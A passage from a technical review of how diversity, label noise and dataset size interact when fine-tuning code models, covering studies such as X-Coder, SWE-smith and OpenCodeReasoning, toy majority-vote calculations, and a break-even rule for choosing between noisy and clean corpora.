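| 10 | 88% | 71% | 0% |
| 15 | 84% | 59% | 0% |
| 20 | 73% | 28% | 7% |
| 1, 5, 10, 15 or 20 | 94% | 94% | 62% |

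Using 500 rules with varied strings worked nearly as well as using 1,000 rules with the best single setting. Variety in one part of the input can evidently make up for some lack of variety in another.

Zhang and colleagues found similar behaviour in a pretrained model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned to replace a word in a sentence with an encrypted version of another word. When the training data contained few different instructions, the model learned only to copy the sentences that needed no change. In a set with 9,000 instructions, discarding half the examples evenly across the instructions did no harm, but discarding them unevenly made generalisation worse.

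These results leave little doubt that diversity can decide whether a model generalises at all, but the thresholds of 300 and 1,000 should not be applied to code. Every "unseen task" was a string replacement, so a single procedure solved all of them, and the model only had to see enough rules to learn it. Coding tasks such as fixing a database query and drawing a chart share no such procedure. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no theory of why the transition occurs.

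### General instructions in a coding dataset

In *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024), the same researchers looked for a similar effect in code. They fine-tuned two models on 20,000 examples, first using only coding exercises and then replacing some of them with everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The scores are averages over HumanEval, MBPP and the extended versions of both.

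| General instructions among the 20,000 | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | CodeQwen 7B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.2% | 65.4% |
| 1,000 | 66.2% | 67.2% |
| 2,000 | 67.1% | 68.1% |
| 3,000 | 66.2% | 67.9% |
| 5,000 | 64.5% | 66.9% |

(The published scores for 4,000 are identical for both models on every benchmark, which is almost certainly a copying mistake, so the table omits them.)

Both models did best with 10% general instructions. The gain was modest, and for DeepSeek-Coder it came almost entirely from HumanEval, where its score rose by six points (ten problems). Its score on the original MBPP fell slightly. General instructions don't add new kinds of programming, so they may only have made the models better at reading descriptions.

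*Only-IF* (2024), an extended version of the study, emphasises that the best 20,000-example mixture beat 75,000 coding examples, by 67.1% to 66.4%. That comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers trained all the model's parameters in the larger runs but apparently used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, in the smaller ones. A comparison among the 75,000-example runs is more convincing, since replacing just 1,000 of the coding examples with general instructions raised the score from 66.4% to 68.1%.

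### More problems or more solutions

More recent work on code models has tested diversity within programming itself. *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) generated artificial contest problems and compared adding problems with adding solutions to the same problems. With the total fixed at 64,000 solutions, one solution to each of 64,000 problems worked best, followed by four to each of 16,000 and then eight to each of 8,000.

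The same pattern held with 200,000 solutions. These are the scores on LiveCodeBench for a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Training data | All problems | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 problems, 8 solutions each | 52.5% | 82.0% | 67.4% | 27.7% |
| 200,000 problems, 1 solution each | 60.3% | 96.8% | 73.3% | 37.8% |

The largest improvement was on easy problems. Wu and colleagues think the smaller set of problems left out some common patterns, which would fit the coverage argument. In a separate comparison, 64,000 problems with one verified solution each gave 53.4%, slightly more than the 200,000 solutions to 25,000 problems did.

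Adding solutions to existing problems still has some value. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) kept the set of problems fixed and trained models on one, two or five solutions to each. Average pass@1 was higher with two or five solutions than with one. However, the models given more solutions received more data as well as more variety, whereas Wu and colleagues held the total constant. Together, the findings suggest that new problems are more useful than extra solutions when the amount of data is fixed, but that adding solutions can help when no new problems are available.

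Variety in coding style also matters. *CodeAlchemy* (2026) describes rewriting existing code in various ways before training on it. One pass over a varied mixture gave 46.3% on HumanEval, compared with 35.4% for five passes over code that a model had rewritten into a standard form and 31.1% for five passes over the raw code. But the standardised code reduced the MBPP score to 4.0%, evidently because standardising can remove conventions that a model needs to see.

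### Repositories and environments

For coding agents, a new kind of task often means a new repository, with its own layout, dependencies and way of running tests. An agent trained on few repositories can learn to rely on their peculiarities, much as the *K2-Horizon* model relied on its files being in `/workspace`.

The first large training collections had little diversity. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) used tasks from 11 repositories. Performance kept rising as the researchers added recorded sessions, up to 491, and they concluded that repository diversity was not yet a bottleneck. This result shows that more sessions helped, but it doesn't rule out that the same number of sessions from more repositories would have helped more.

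Three later experiments tested that directly by fixing the number of sessions:

- *SWE-smith* (2025) drew 700 sessions from 4, 25, 50 or 100 repositories. Performance on SWE-bench Verified rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of repositories, so going from 50 to 100 should help about as much as going from 4 to 8.
- Xie and colleagues compared 500 sessions from 7 large repositories with 500 from 500 repositories. The second set gave better results on the 50 easier SWE-bench tasks.
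- Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CLI-Gym*, had an agent break working software environments, then trained other models on successful repairs. With 100 sessions in total, scores on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, rose steadily as they included more repositories.

The agreement is encouraging because the three teams used different training tasks and two kinds of evaluation. But all three experiments were small, with no more than a few hundred sessions each. Lin and colleagues also found that adding sessions from their 29 repositories stopped helping much after about 200. They suggest that task diversity and quality may matter more than quantity at that point.

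Newer collections include far more repositories:

- *SWE-World* (2026) replaces the real software environment with a simulated one, so its builders could keep repositories that are hard to install.
- *daVinci-Env* (2026) introduces OpenSWE, a set of working environments for Python projects.

| Collection | Tasks | Repositories | Tasks per repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 2,438 | 11 | 222 |
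| SWE-smith | about 50,000 | 128 | about 390 |
| CLI-Gym | 1,655 | 29 | 57 |
| SWE-World | about 16,600 | 3,763 | 4 |
| OpenSWE | 45,320 | about 12,800 | 4 |

SWE-smith has about 20 times as many tasks as SWE-Gym but is even more concentrated. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026), which describes a collection of 100,000 tasks, also criticises SWE-Gym for its low variety. Models trained on OpenSWE improved steadily with the logarithm of the amount of data and showed no sign of levelling off. Adding data from such a broad collection usually adds repositories too, so this result doesn't separate the effect of size from that of diversity. *DeNovoSWE* (2026) reports that a strict quality filter can narrow a collection by removing the hardest repositories.

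A dataset drawn from many repositories can still cover only one type of task. In the comparison by Xie and colleagues, training a 32-billion-parameter model on SWE-Gym's issue-fixing sessions raised its issue-fixing score from 7.0% to 20.6% but lowered its test-writing score from 9.0% to 2.8%. Training on one type of task doesn't always damage other skills, though. SWE-smith's issue-fixing sessions raised the test-writing score slightly, to 10.6%.

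The evidence that mixing types of task helps is weaker than the evidence for mixing repositories. In *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025), a mixture that included general programming, reproducing issues and building libraries clearly beat issue-fixing alone, even at fixing issues. But the mixture contained 704 sessions and the issue-fixing set only 213, so the gain may come partly from the extra data.

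### When variety dilutes training

Many developers need a model for one particular job, and examples of other tasks use up part of the training budget. *SWE-smith* provides the most direct support for this objection. It compares two 7-billion-parameter models, one trained on 700 sessions from SymPy alone and the other on 700 sessions from 100 repositories. The specialist solved 21.2% of later SymPy tasks, and the generalist solved 13.6%. Further training on the SymPy sessions raised a stronger model's score from 33.3% to 42.4%. The specialists lost only a little on other projects.

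There were only 22 of these SymPy tasks, so each difference is about two tasks. Xie and colleagues saw no benefit from training on the repositories used in the evaluation. Their 500 sessions covered 12 repositories and taught the agent to find functions, whereas the SymPy sessions covered one project in much more depth and had the agent fix bugs. That may explain the disagreement, but nobody has tested it.

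If the reducible loss on the target task is proportional to the amount of relevant data to the power −0.3, as in the scaling law for code, then replacing 10% of the relevant examples with other material raises that loss by only 3%. Replacing a quarter raises it by 9%, and replacing half by 23%. The law comes from pretraining, so these figures are only a guide to fine-tuning. They suggest why a small amount of other material can do more good than harm, since the examples it replaces were adding little.

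The fine-tuning results fit this account. The benefit of general instructions peaked when they made up 10% of the 20,000 examples and had nearly vanished at 25% for DeepSeek-Coder. With 75,000 examples, replacing 15,000 of them with an equal mixture of general instructions and reasoning problems lowered the score from 66.4% to 65.9%. Zhang and colleagues found a similar peak when they trained a model to apply algebraic rules and tested it on more complicated expressions than it had seen. The model did better when the training data included some unrelated rules, but worse when it included too many.

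How much variety a model can use may also depend on its size. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) reports that on question answering, a model with 124 million parameters got worse as its machine-written training data became more diverse. A model with a billion parameters improved at first and then declined. These were text tasks and very small models by current standards, so a large code model could start to get worse only at a much higher level of diversity.

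## How noise, size and diversity act on one another

With a fixed number of training examples, a developer can collect several for each task or one for each of many more tasks. With several examples per task, the correct labels can outweigh an incorrect one, while including more tasks covers more of what users ask for.

### A majority vote over 3,000 labels

Suppose that tasks have nothing in common, so a label for one doesn't help the model with another. The model learns the most common label for each task and fails on any task without one. The developer can afford 3,000 labels. Each is wrong with probability 0.2, and the wrong labels for a task are all the same, as if every careless programmer wrote the same short leap-year rule.

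With one label per task, the model is right on 80% of the tasks it covers. With three, it is right if at least two labels are correct, which has probability

(1 − η)³ + 3η(1 − η)² = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896.

| Labels per task | Tasks covered | Accuracy on covered tasks | Tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 80% | 2,400 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 89.6% | 896 |
| 5 | 600 | 94.2% | 565 |

With 3,000 labels, collecting one label per task gets the most tasks right at any noise rate below one half. It gets more than 1,500 right, while three labels per task can't get more than 1,000 right even if every vote succeeds. A model trained with five labels per task can do less than a quarter as many tasks as a model trained with one, but a benchmark that contained only tasks covered by the training data would favour it.

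This holds only if there are 3,000 different tasks worth covering. If users only ask for 600, the first 600 labels give 80% accuracy, and the other 2,400 can only be used to relabel the same tasks, which raises accuracy to 94.2%.

The vote also assumes that the model always gives its most probable output. With plain sampling, accuracy stays at 80%.

### When the answer changes

The next table changes one assumption at a time. In the second column, no two wrong labels for a task are the same, and the model breaks ties at random. In the third, the errors are systematic, so every label is wrong for 20% of tasks and right for the rest. In the last, 90% of requests concern 600 popular tasks, which the developer labels first, and the other 10% are spread evenly over 2,400 tasks.

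| Labels per task | Tasks right, scattered errors | Tasks right, systematic errors | Requests answered correctly, concentrated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 80.0% |
| 3 | 928 | 800 | 82.1% |
| 5 | 597 | 480 | 84.8% |

A majority vote corrects scattered errors more easily, but labelling every task once still works much better than labelling fewer tasks several times. Repeated labels don't correct systematic errors, so accuracy on the covered tasks stays at 80%. Giving each popular task five labels works better than giving every task one label only when the popular tasks attract more than about 85% of requests.

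The conflict between breadth and accuracy largely disappears when tasks share structure. Suppose the 3,000 tasks fall into 300 families of ten, and one rule solves a whole family. With one label per task, a model that recognises the families can take the majority of ten labels for each rule, and it is right on about 98% of tasks. Breadth then no longer reduces accuracy. But the model has to discover the shared rule first, and in the string-rewriting experiments of Zhang and colleagues, no model did so with fewer than 300 different rules.

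Real code falls between these cases. Two functions that parse dates have much in common, while a date parser and a chart library share little beyond the programming language.

### More examples remove random errors but not systematic ones

If labels act as votes, random errors should fade as labels accumulate, but systematic errors should not. The program-classification experiments described earlier are consistent with this, since pretrained models lost far less accuracy with 50% random noise than with 40% consistent noise.

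There is also direct evidence from code, although it concerns making labels instead of training on them. For X-Coder, Wu and colleagues labelled each test input with the most common output from several model-written solutions. On 500 problems with known answers, this output was correct 94.4% of the time with 4 solutions and 95.1% with 16. If the solutions had erred independently, 16 votes should have been right more than 99.9% of the time, so most of the remaining errors must be ones that the same model makes repeatedly. In another comparison, four votes from one model were right 89.9% of the time, and two votes each from two different models were right 92.6% of the time. This gain of 2.7 percentage points from using a second model was larger than the 0.7 points gained by going from 4 votes to 16.

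Large models can tolerate a surprising amount of bad data if they can recognise it. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, added junk to a pool of 670 million tokens of web text. One kind of junk was strings of invented words, and the other was real documents with their words shuffled. A model with 15 million parameters got worse. With 330 million parameters and enough training, adding up to four times as much shuffled text as there was ordinary text made the model slightly better, presumably because shuffled documents still show which words occur together. (The page of results includes an eightfold addition, which had not caught up when training stopped.)

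Mohri and colleagues explain this with a linear model that predicts outputs for several tasks whose inputs don't overlap. The model's rank r limits how many independent patterns it can store. If the data contain ρ patterns with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … , the best achievable loss exceeds the unavoidable noise by

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + … + σ²ᵨ,

which is zero once r reaches ρ. A large enough model can store the junk separately, while a small one has to give up something useful to make room.

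The argument holds only if the input reveals which data are junk. The first word of a document doesn't reveal this, and the model trained with shuffled text lost its advantage on first words. Mohri and colleagues therefore expect wrongly labelled data to stay harmful, since a model will learn that the capital of France is Copenhagen if it reads this often enough. A faulty leap-year function paired with an ordinary description is this kind of noise, because the description doesn't show whether the function is correct.

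### Noise does most harm where examples are few

In the toy calculation, 20% noise lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points with one label per task, 10.4 with three and 5.8 with five. If the same holds for code, the errors in a corpus mostly lower accuracy on its rare tasks.

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, measured something close to this on web text. They trained a small language model on 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion tokens, with seven noise levels at each size and three runs of each combination. To corrupt a sample, they replaced half its tokens with random ones. They then added a quality term to the usual scaling law:

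L = A/N^α + B/(D^β × Q^γ) + E,

where Q is the share of samples left untouched. The loss caused by noise is therefore (B/D^β) × (Q^−γ − 1), which shrinks as the data grow. Their fitted values for text were B = 1,428, β = 0.395 and γ = 0.389. With half the samples corrupted, the law gives these increases:

| Training tokens | Increase in loss |
|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.30 |
| 1 billion | 0.12 |
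| 10 billion | 0.05 |

The results match the prediction, but the experiment varied the total amount of text rather than the number of examples per task. A corpus of 10 billion tokens can contain only one example of a rare library call, and these results don't show how much a wrong label on that example would matter.

### Does noise change the constant, the exponent or the floor?

A quality term can enter a scaling law in three places. If noise raises only the constant B, a fixed multiple of the data makes up for it. If noise lowers the exponent β, the multiple needed grows as the target loss falls. If noise raises the floor E, more data cannot make up for it.

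In Subramanyam and colleagues' law, noise changes only the constant. Keeping the loss the same requires Q^(−γ/β) times as much data, or about twice as much when half the text samples are corrupted. The model learned almost nothing from the corrupted half, but that half did little damage to what it learned from the clean half. In translation, where they blanked out half the tokens in each corrupted sentence pair, the factor was about 1.6. A 2022 translation study by Bansal and colleagues found that moderate noise mainly shifts the scaling curve without changing its exponent.

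Subramanyam and colleagues seem to compare the wrong exponent with theory when they conclude that models are more robust than theory predicts. They found that γ was well below the theoretical values of 1 for noisy measurements and 2 for flipped labels. But those values describe how the effective amount of data depends on quality, and the law then raises that amount to the power β. The comparable exponent is therefore γ/β, which is about 1.0 for text and 0.7 for translation. The text result matches the prediction for noisy measurements. Neither experiment flipped labels, so neither tests the 1/(1 − 2η)² factor.

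The floor probably stayed where it was because the model recognised corrupted samples after a few tokens and adjusted. With half the samples corrupted, a quarter of all tokens were random. A model that couldn't tell clean samples from corrupted ones would learn to give the right tokens only three quarters of their proper probability. That would raise the loss by 0.29 (−ln 0.75) at every dataset size, but at 10 billion tokens the fitted increase is only 0.05. In Liu and Jin's GPT-2 experiment, by contrast, the loss rose by about as much as unrecognisable noise should raise it. So recognisable noise may affect the constant, and unrecognisable noise may affect the floor. Mislabelled code would mostly be unrecognisable, though no scaling study has tested this on code.

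Other recent laws disagree about where quality enters. *Meta-Scaling Laws* (2026) gives each corpus a score ρ between 0 and 1 for its information resolution, and lets it affect both the data term and the floor:

L_data = (B/D^β) × ρ^−ν, floor = E_s + κ(1 − ρ)^μ,

where E_s is the floor at ρ = 1. With the fitted values (ν = 0.19, κ = 2.61, μ = 1) and a corpus at ρ = 0.54, the data term is 12% larger than at ρ = 1, and the floor is 1.2 higher. More data reduces the first effect and leaves the second untouched. These coefficients come from comparing different corpora, however, and some kinds of text are simply harder to predict than others.

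In the largest study, *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) prepared 23 versions of a web corpus by filtering, removing duplicates or having a model rewrite the text. They trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters and found that the scaling law's constants, exponents and loss floor all changed. Under filtering, versions with a better data exponent β almost always had a worse constant B (a rank correlation of 0.96).

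A correlation that strong may partly result from the curve fitting, because over a limited range of dataset sizes, a curve with a larger B and a larger β can look much like one with smaller values of both. Unlike injecting noise, filtering changes what a corpus is about as well as how many errors it contains, so a new exponent after filtering isn't evidence that noise changes exponents. Current evidence suggests that whether noise changes the constant or the exponent depends on the type of noise, and the only experiments that varied noise alone suggest that it changes the constant.

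### The best data treatment depends on scale

If treatments change the constant and the exponent in opposite directions, their loss curves can cross. Ardalani and colleagues found that this happened frequently, so the treatment that was better with small models or little data was often worse at a larger scale. The ranking also depended on whether model size, data or computation was the limiting resource. At the computing budget of Llama 3.1, whose largest model has 405 billion parameters, the optimal token-to-parameter ratios under their fitted laws differed between treatments by a factor of up to 182.

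Mohri and colleagues found such a reversal when comparing their unfiltered pool with five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of its tokens. The unfiltered pool was the worst of the six at small computing budgets, but it eventually became the best for models with at least 330 million parameters. The reversal came later with larger pools. For a model with a billion parameters, it took about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion.

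*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports a similar shift without repeated passes over the data. Keeping only the top 3% of documents worked best at small compute budgets, but lighter filtering overtook it as compute grew. The shift was much more gradual when training got longer but model size stayed fixed, which suggests that model size accounts for much of it. However, *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend in the best threshold after accounting for noise between runs. All four studies used web text, so the direction of the effect for code is a guess. The practical difficulty also applies to code, since developers usually test filters on small models.

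### Duplicates can entrench a wrong label

When a file is duplicated, its label counts more than once in a majority vote. Suppose a task has five independent labels, each with a 20% chance of being wrong. The majority is then right 94.2% of the time. If one of the five, chosen at random, appears three times, accuracy falls to 88.1%. If it appears five times, it always outvotes the other four, and accuracy falls to 80%, the same as with a single label. The average noise rate is 20% in all three cases, so an audit that sampled labels at random wouldn't reveal the problem.

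Removing duplicates helps. In Ardalani and colleagues' experiments, deleting exact duplicates removed 17% of the web text, and by their fitted curves a model then needed about a hundredth of the computation to reach the same loss. The smaller dataset alone can't explain a reduction that large. OpenCoder's benchmark scores also rose with stricter deduplication.

Neither experiment checked whether the copied files were wrong, so the gains could also come from less wasted training or a more even mix of files. Al-Kaswan and colleagues found that models reproduce bugs most often when the corpus contains only the buggy version, which fits the voting account a little better, but they didn't vary the number of copies. It would be easy to test the account directly by inserting the same wrong function once, ten times and a hundred times among a fixed number of correct ones, and counting how often the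 model writes it.

### Filters can remove rare but correct examples

Suppose a checker examines the 3,000 single labels from the first table and catches 90% of the wrong ones, but also rejects 20% of the correct ones, perhaps because unusual code looks suspicious. The noise rate falls from 20% to 3%, but the number of tasks the model gets right also falls, from 2,400 to 1,920. When tasks share nothing and each has one label, no filter can raise the number of tasks the model gets right, because the model fails a task whether its label is wrong or missing. Filtering helps only if the wrong labels also damage the model's performance on other tasks.

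Ahmad, Narenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCodeReasoning*, found a striking case with contest problems. They had the model DeepSeek-R1 write solutions with its reasoning, ran the problems' unit tests, and fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on three selections:

| Solutions used | Examples | LiveCodeBench | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 445,618 | 54.1% | 16.6% |
| Passed the tests | 151,251 | 47.0% | 15.3% |
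| Failed the tests | 151,251 | 52.3% | 15.5% |

When the number of examples was equal, training on failed solutions beat training on correct ones by 5.3 points on LiveCodeBench, but by only 0.2 on CodeContests. Ahmad and colleagues noticed that the failed solutions came from harder problems, so filtering them out had also removed difficult material. They decided to prioritise variety of problems over correctness.

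The experiment is good evidence that this filter did harm, but it doesn't show that wrong solutions are harmless. The two equal-sized sets differ in difficulty as well as correctness, and a long piece of reasoning can teach useful steps even if the final program fails. Some rejected programs may also have been correct. A fairer comparison would use the same problems in both sets, with correct solutions in one and wrong solutions in the other.

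The advantage of the full set is even harder to interpret, because it may come partly from extra training updates. If these runs used the same three passes and batch size as the main ones, training took about 5,200 updates on the full set and about 1,800 on each smaller set. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), which trains a model to choose between answer options, controls for this difference. Four passes took 12 updates on 5% of its data and 160 on all of it, so it added runs with equal numbers of updates.

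Wu and colleagues got the opposite result when they checked solutions. Training on 64,000 verified solutions gave 53.4% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 47.0% for 64,000 unverified ones. Their procedure generated several solutions to each problem and kept the best, so it could often correct a label that Ahmad and colleagues' filter would have dropped, which probably explains much of the disagreement. They did discard the 36.9% of problems on which GPT-5 passed none of the tests. People who checked 150 of the resulting tasks found that 12.7% of the chosen solutions were still wrong.

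A third set of experiments, in *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), compared many ways of building a dataset of 31,600 reasoning examples in mathematics, code and science. None of the methods for filtering answers improved the results significantly. Taking questions from the best one or two sources worked better than using 8 or 16, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. The sources varied widely in quality. Among those for code, the best gave an average of 27.5% on coding benchmarks and one of the weakest gave 7.0%. Adding sources therefore lowered the quality of the questions while increasing their variety. One large source can also cover many kinds of task, so using fewer sources doesn't necessarily make a dataset much less diverse.

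### Experiments on code that vary two factors

To show that two factors interact, an experiment has to vary each of them at more than one level of the other. For noise and size, the smallest version needs four training sets: small and clean, small and noisy, large and clean, large and noisy. The studies of code that come closest fall short in different ways:

| Study | Noise | Size | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
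| Wu and colleagues | compared at one size only | 32,000 to 200,000 examples | new problems against extra solutions |
| Ahmad and colleagues | changed by the filter | changed by the filter | changed by the filter |
| *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* | not varied | varied | new prompts against extra responses |
| *Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* | not varied | 5,000 to 25,000 examples | compared separately |
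| *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* | altered inputs, not wrong outputs | a quarter to three times the original | not varied |
| *MANTRA* | 0% to 15% | not varied | not varied |

The best evidence is on how size and diversity interact. Wu and colleagues found that new problems help more than extra solutions. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compares seven fine-tuning sets that grew from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples of mathematics and code. A regression gave a coefficient of 4.83 for the number of prompts and 2.64 for the number of responses per prompt, both on logarithmic scales. This supports Wu and colleagues' finding only weakly, because the regression estimates three numbers from seven points and the later sets often increased prompts and responses together. The coefficients measure the effect of a typical difference between these particular sets, so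 they don't mean that doubling the prompts helps nearly twice as much as doubling the responses.

*Increasing LLM Coding Capabilities through Diverse Synthetic Coding Tasks* (2025) shows the usual diminishing returns from dataset size. A model with 2 billion parameters scored 33.5% on HumanEval after training on 5,000 synthetic tasks, 36.6% after 10,000 and 37.8% after 25,000. The paper compared uniform and varied subsets in a separate experiment, so its results don't show whether variety matters more in a small dataset.

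*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) trained models on altered inputs to make them less sensitive to such changes. Reducing the amount of training data below the original made every model worse. Doubling the original amount helped some models, including one whose performance loss on altered problems shrank by 27.4%, but tripling it usually gave no further improvement. The training outputs stayed correct, so this is closer to a study of diversity than of label noise.

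*MANTRA* (2025) adds wrong labels at rates of 5%, 10% and 15%, and tests a method that drops suspicious examples during fine-tuning. With that method, five code models lost little performance, but their tasks were code summarisation and commit classification, not code generation.

None of these studies varies label noise independently of dataset size or diversity while training a model to write programs. CleanTest doesn't isolate noise either. Zhang and colleagues report that training on the cleaned Methods2Test dataset took 25.45% less time on average, so the amount of training changed along with the noise.

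Several plausible causal claims about code generation therefore lack a direct test. We don't know how much extra code makes up for a given share of random label errors, or whether the same noise rate harms rare tasks more than common ones. No experiment has separated the harm of copying wrong code from that of copying code in general. Lost coverage could explain Ahmad and colleagues' result, but they didn't make the comparison on the same problems needed to show this.

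## Choosing between a larger corpus and a cleaner one

Nobody has measured how much extra code makes up for a given share of wrong labels, so a developer choosing between a large noisy corpus and a small clean one must estimate it. The theory of random noise gives a simple rule for estimating it, but experiments on filtering, correcting and rewriting training data show where that rule is unreliable.

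### A break-even rule

A filter classifies candidate pairs as ones to keep or discard, so it has a precision and a recall, just like a rule for linking tests to methods. Stricter filters usually have higher precision, which means a lower noise rate η, but lower recall.

Angluin and Laird's result for random errors in yes-or-no labels implies that n pairs with noise rate η are worth about

n(1 − 2η)²

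clean pairs. For a corpus with C correct pairs and W wrong ones, this equals (C − W)² / (C + W). To choose between two filters, a developer can calculate this value for the pairs each one keeps and take the filter with the larger value.

Suppose some projects contain 10,000 true links between tests and methods. A strict naming rule finds 11% of them and makes no mistakes, which gives 1,100 correct pairs. A relaxed rule finds half of them but also adds wrong ones.

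| Noise rate of the relaxed set | Pairs in the set | Worth in clean pairs | As a share of all true links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5,556 | 3,556 | 35.6% |
| 20% | 6,250 | 2,250 | 22.5% |
| 30% | 7,143 | 1,143 | 11.4% |
| 35% | 7,692 | 692 | 6.9% |
| 40% | 8,333 | 333 | 3.3% |

The strict rule becomes the better choice at a noise rate of about 30%. At 35%, the relaxed set is seven times as large as the strict one but less useful.

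An intermediate rule may work better than either extreme. In White and Krinke's *TCTracer* measurements, requiring only that a test's name contain the method's name gave 91% precision and 35% recall, which is equivalent to having about 26% of the true links. Choosing the last method called before the assertion found far more links, but with 63% precision, so it is equivalent to having only about 7%.

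The same calculation shows when to clean an existing corpus. Take a filter that removes 90% of the wrong pairs but also 20% of the correct ones. Applied to 100,000 pairs with 20% noise, it raises their worth from 36,000 to about 58,000. With 5% noise, it lowers their worth from 81,000 to about 74,500. This filter helps only if more than about 8% of the pairs are wrong.

Choosing between the relaxed and strict sets makes little difference near the break-even point. Even at 20% noise, where the relaxed set has twice the effective size of the strict one, the scaling law for code predicts that its reducible loss will be only about 19% lower.

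### Where the rule fails

The rule undervalues a corpus whose errors are scattered. It gives a corpus with 50% noise no value, but pretrained models that classified programs lost at most two percentage points of accuracy at that rate, because the wrong labels rarely matched one another. The rule also undervalues a corpus if the model can recognise bad examples and learn nothing from them, since the corpus is then worth roughly its number of correct pairs. In the example, the relaxed set is then worth 5,000 at every noise rate, and the strict rule never produces a more valuable set.

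With systematic errors, the rule is too optimistic, because more pairs from the same faulty linking rule only reinforce its mistakes.

The rule also treats all pairs as interchangeable. The 1,100 clean pairs from a strict naming rule would mostly be basic tests, which can't show a model how to test special cases. The earlier toy calculation assumed instead that tasks have nothing in common, and under that assumption a filter with the same error rates did harm. Real corpora lie between these extremes, so a filter that improves average label quality can still lower performance on rare tasks.

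Finally, the formula doesn't apply when η is above one half. Because of the square, it would give a positive value to the ATLAS links, more than half of which were wrong.

### Correcting, deleting or collecting

A developer can also check existing pairs instead of collecting more. Suppose a corpus of 10,000 pairs has 20% noise, which makes it as useful as 3,600 clean pairs. The developer can either check 1,000 of the existing pairs, about 200 of which will be wrong, or collect 1,000 new ones with the same noise rate.

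| Use of the effort | Worth afterwards |
|---|---|
| Check 1,000 pairs and correct the wrong ones | 4,096 |
| Collect 1,000 new pairs | 3,960 |
| Check 1,000 pairs and delete the wrong ones | 3,922 |

Correcting a wrong pair removes a vote for the wrong answer and adds one for the right answer, while deleting it only removes the wrong vote. If a fraction η of the pairs are wrong, checking a pair and correcting it if necessary adds about 4η(1 − 2η) to the value of the corpus, and collecting a new pair adds (1 − 2η)². If the two cost the same, checking is better when η is above one sixth. If checking costs ten times as much, η has to be above about 0.42.

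Scripts can mine pairs with almost no human effort, while He and colleagues cite an audit in which people spent about 108 hours checking 333 code samples, or about 20 minutes each. Checking by hand therefore makes sense for evaluation sets, estimates of the noise rate and small specialised datasets, but large corpora need automatic checks.

Carefully curating a small dataset can have a large effect. He et al. describe a set of security fixes whose makers had removed several kinds of defect by hand. Training on it led to better security and more correct programs than training on an uncurated set about 19 times as large. By the break-even rule, the larger set would need a noise rate above 39% to be worth less than the curated one. The larger set may also have contained systematic errors or many examples irrelevant to security.

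### Five techniques on the same models

The broadest comparison of ways to improve a dataset is *On the Effectiveness of Training Data Optimization for LLM-based Code Generation*, by Kuang, Tian and colleagues (2025). They fine-tuned two Qwen code models and two general Llama models, each with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The data came from MBPP and two collections of contest problems, APPS and CodeContests, each with its own training and test problems. The scores below are pass@1, averaged over the four models.

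| Technique | Change to the training data | APPS | CodeContests | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 8.80% | 6.36% | 38.95% |
| Augmentation | Adds altered versions of solutions that behave the same | 9.15% | 6.97% | 39.05% |
| Cleaning | Drops code that fails to run or triggers severe warnings | 9.70% | 6.97% | 41.05% |
| Selection | Keeps the 20% with the most consistent coding style | 9.45% | 9.02% | 41.45% |
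| Refactoring | Tidies the code with automatic tools | 10.00% | 6.97% | 41.95% |
| Synthesis | Replaces solutions with ones written by Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.15% | 11.07% | 43.70% |

Synthesis had the highest average on all three benchmarks and the best score in nine of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. Selection won the other three, all with Llama models. The Qwen models gained about 6.7 percentage points from synthesis and the Llama models 3.2. (Kuang and colleagues give 15.13 for Qwen, but this doesn't match their own scores.)

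In this experiment, synthesis added new solutions but no new problems. Gemini had up to five attempts at each existing problem, and if none passed the tests, the original solution stayed in the dataset. The gain probably didn't come mainly from replacing wrong programs, because the cleaning step, which also ran the code, hardly changed the CodeContests and MBPP data. Kuang and colleagues suggest that small models learn more easily from a stronger model's solutions. Gemini's solutions had descriptive variable names and a uniform structure, with the code inside a function called `solve`. After this training, models also wrote longer programs, which scored about 5% lower on a standard maintainability index.

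The smaller differences in the table are less reliable because Kuang and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset. On CodeContests, cleaning raised the total number of problems solved by the four models from 31 to 34, out of 488 attempts. On MBPP, it raised the average score by 2.1 points. Yet the distance between the original and cleaned MBPP datasets, measured from embeddings of the code, was only 0.014, compared with 8.4 for synthesis. A change that small seems unlikely to cause a two-point gain, so chance may explain differences of this size.

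The selection result is also hard to interpret. For MBPP, keeping 20% of the data left about 75 examples, yet training on these gave a better average than training on all 374. Every model trained for ten passes, so those trained on the subset also received about a fifth as many updates. The comparison doesn't include the models before fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether the selected examples improved them more or only harmed them less.

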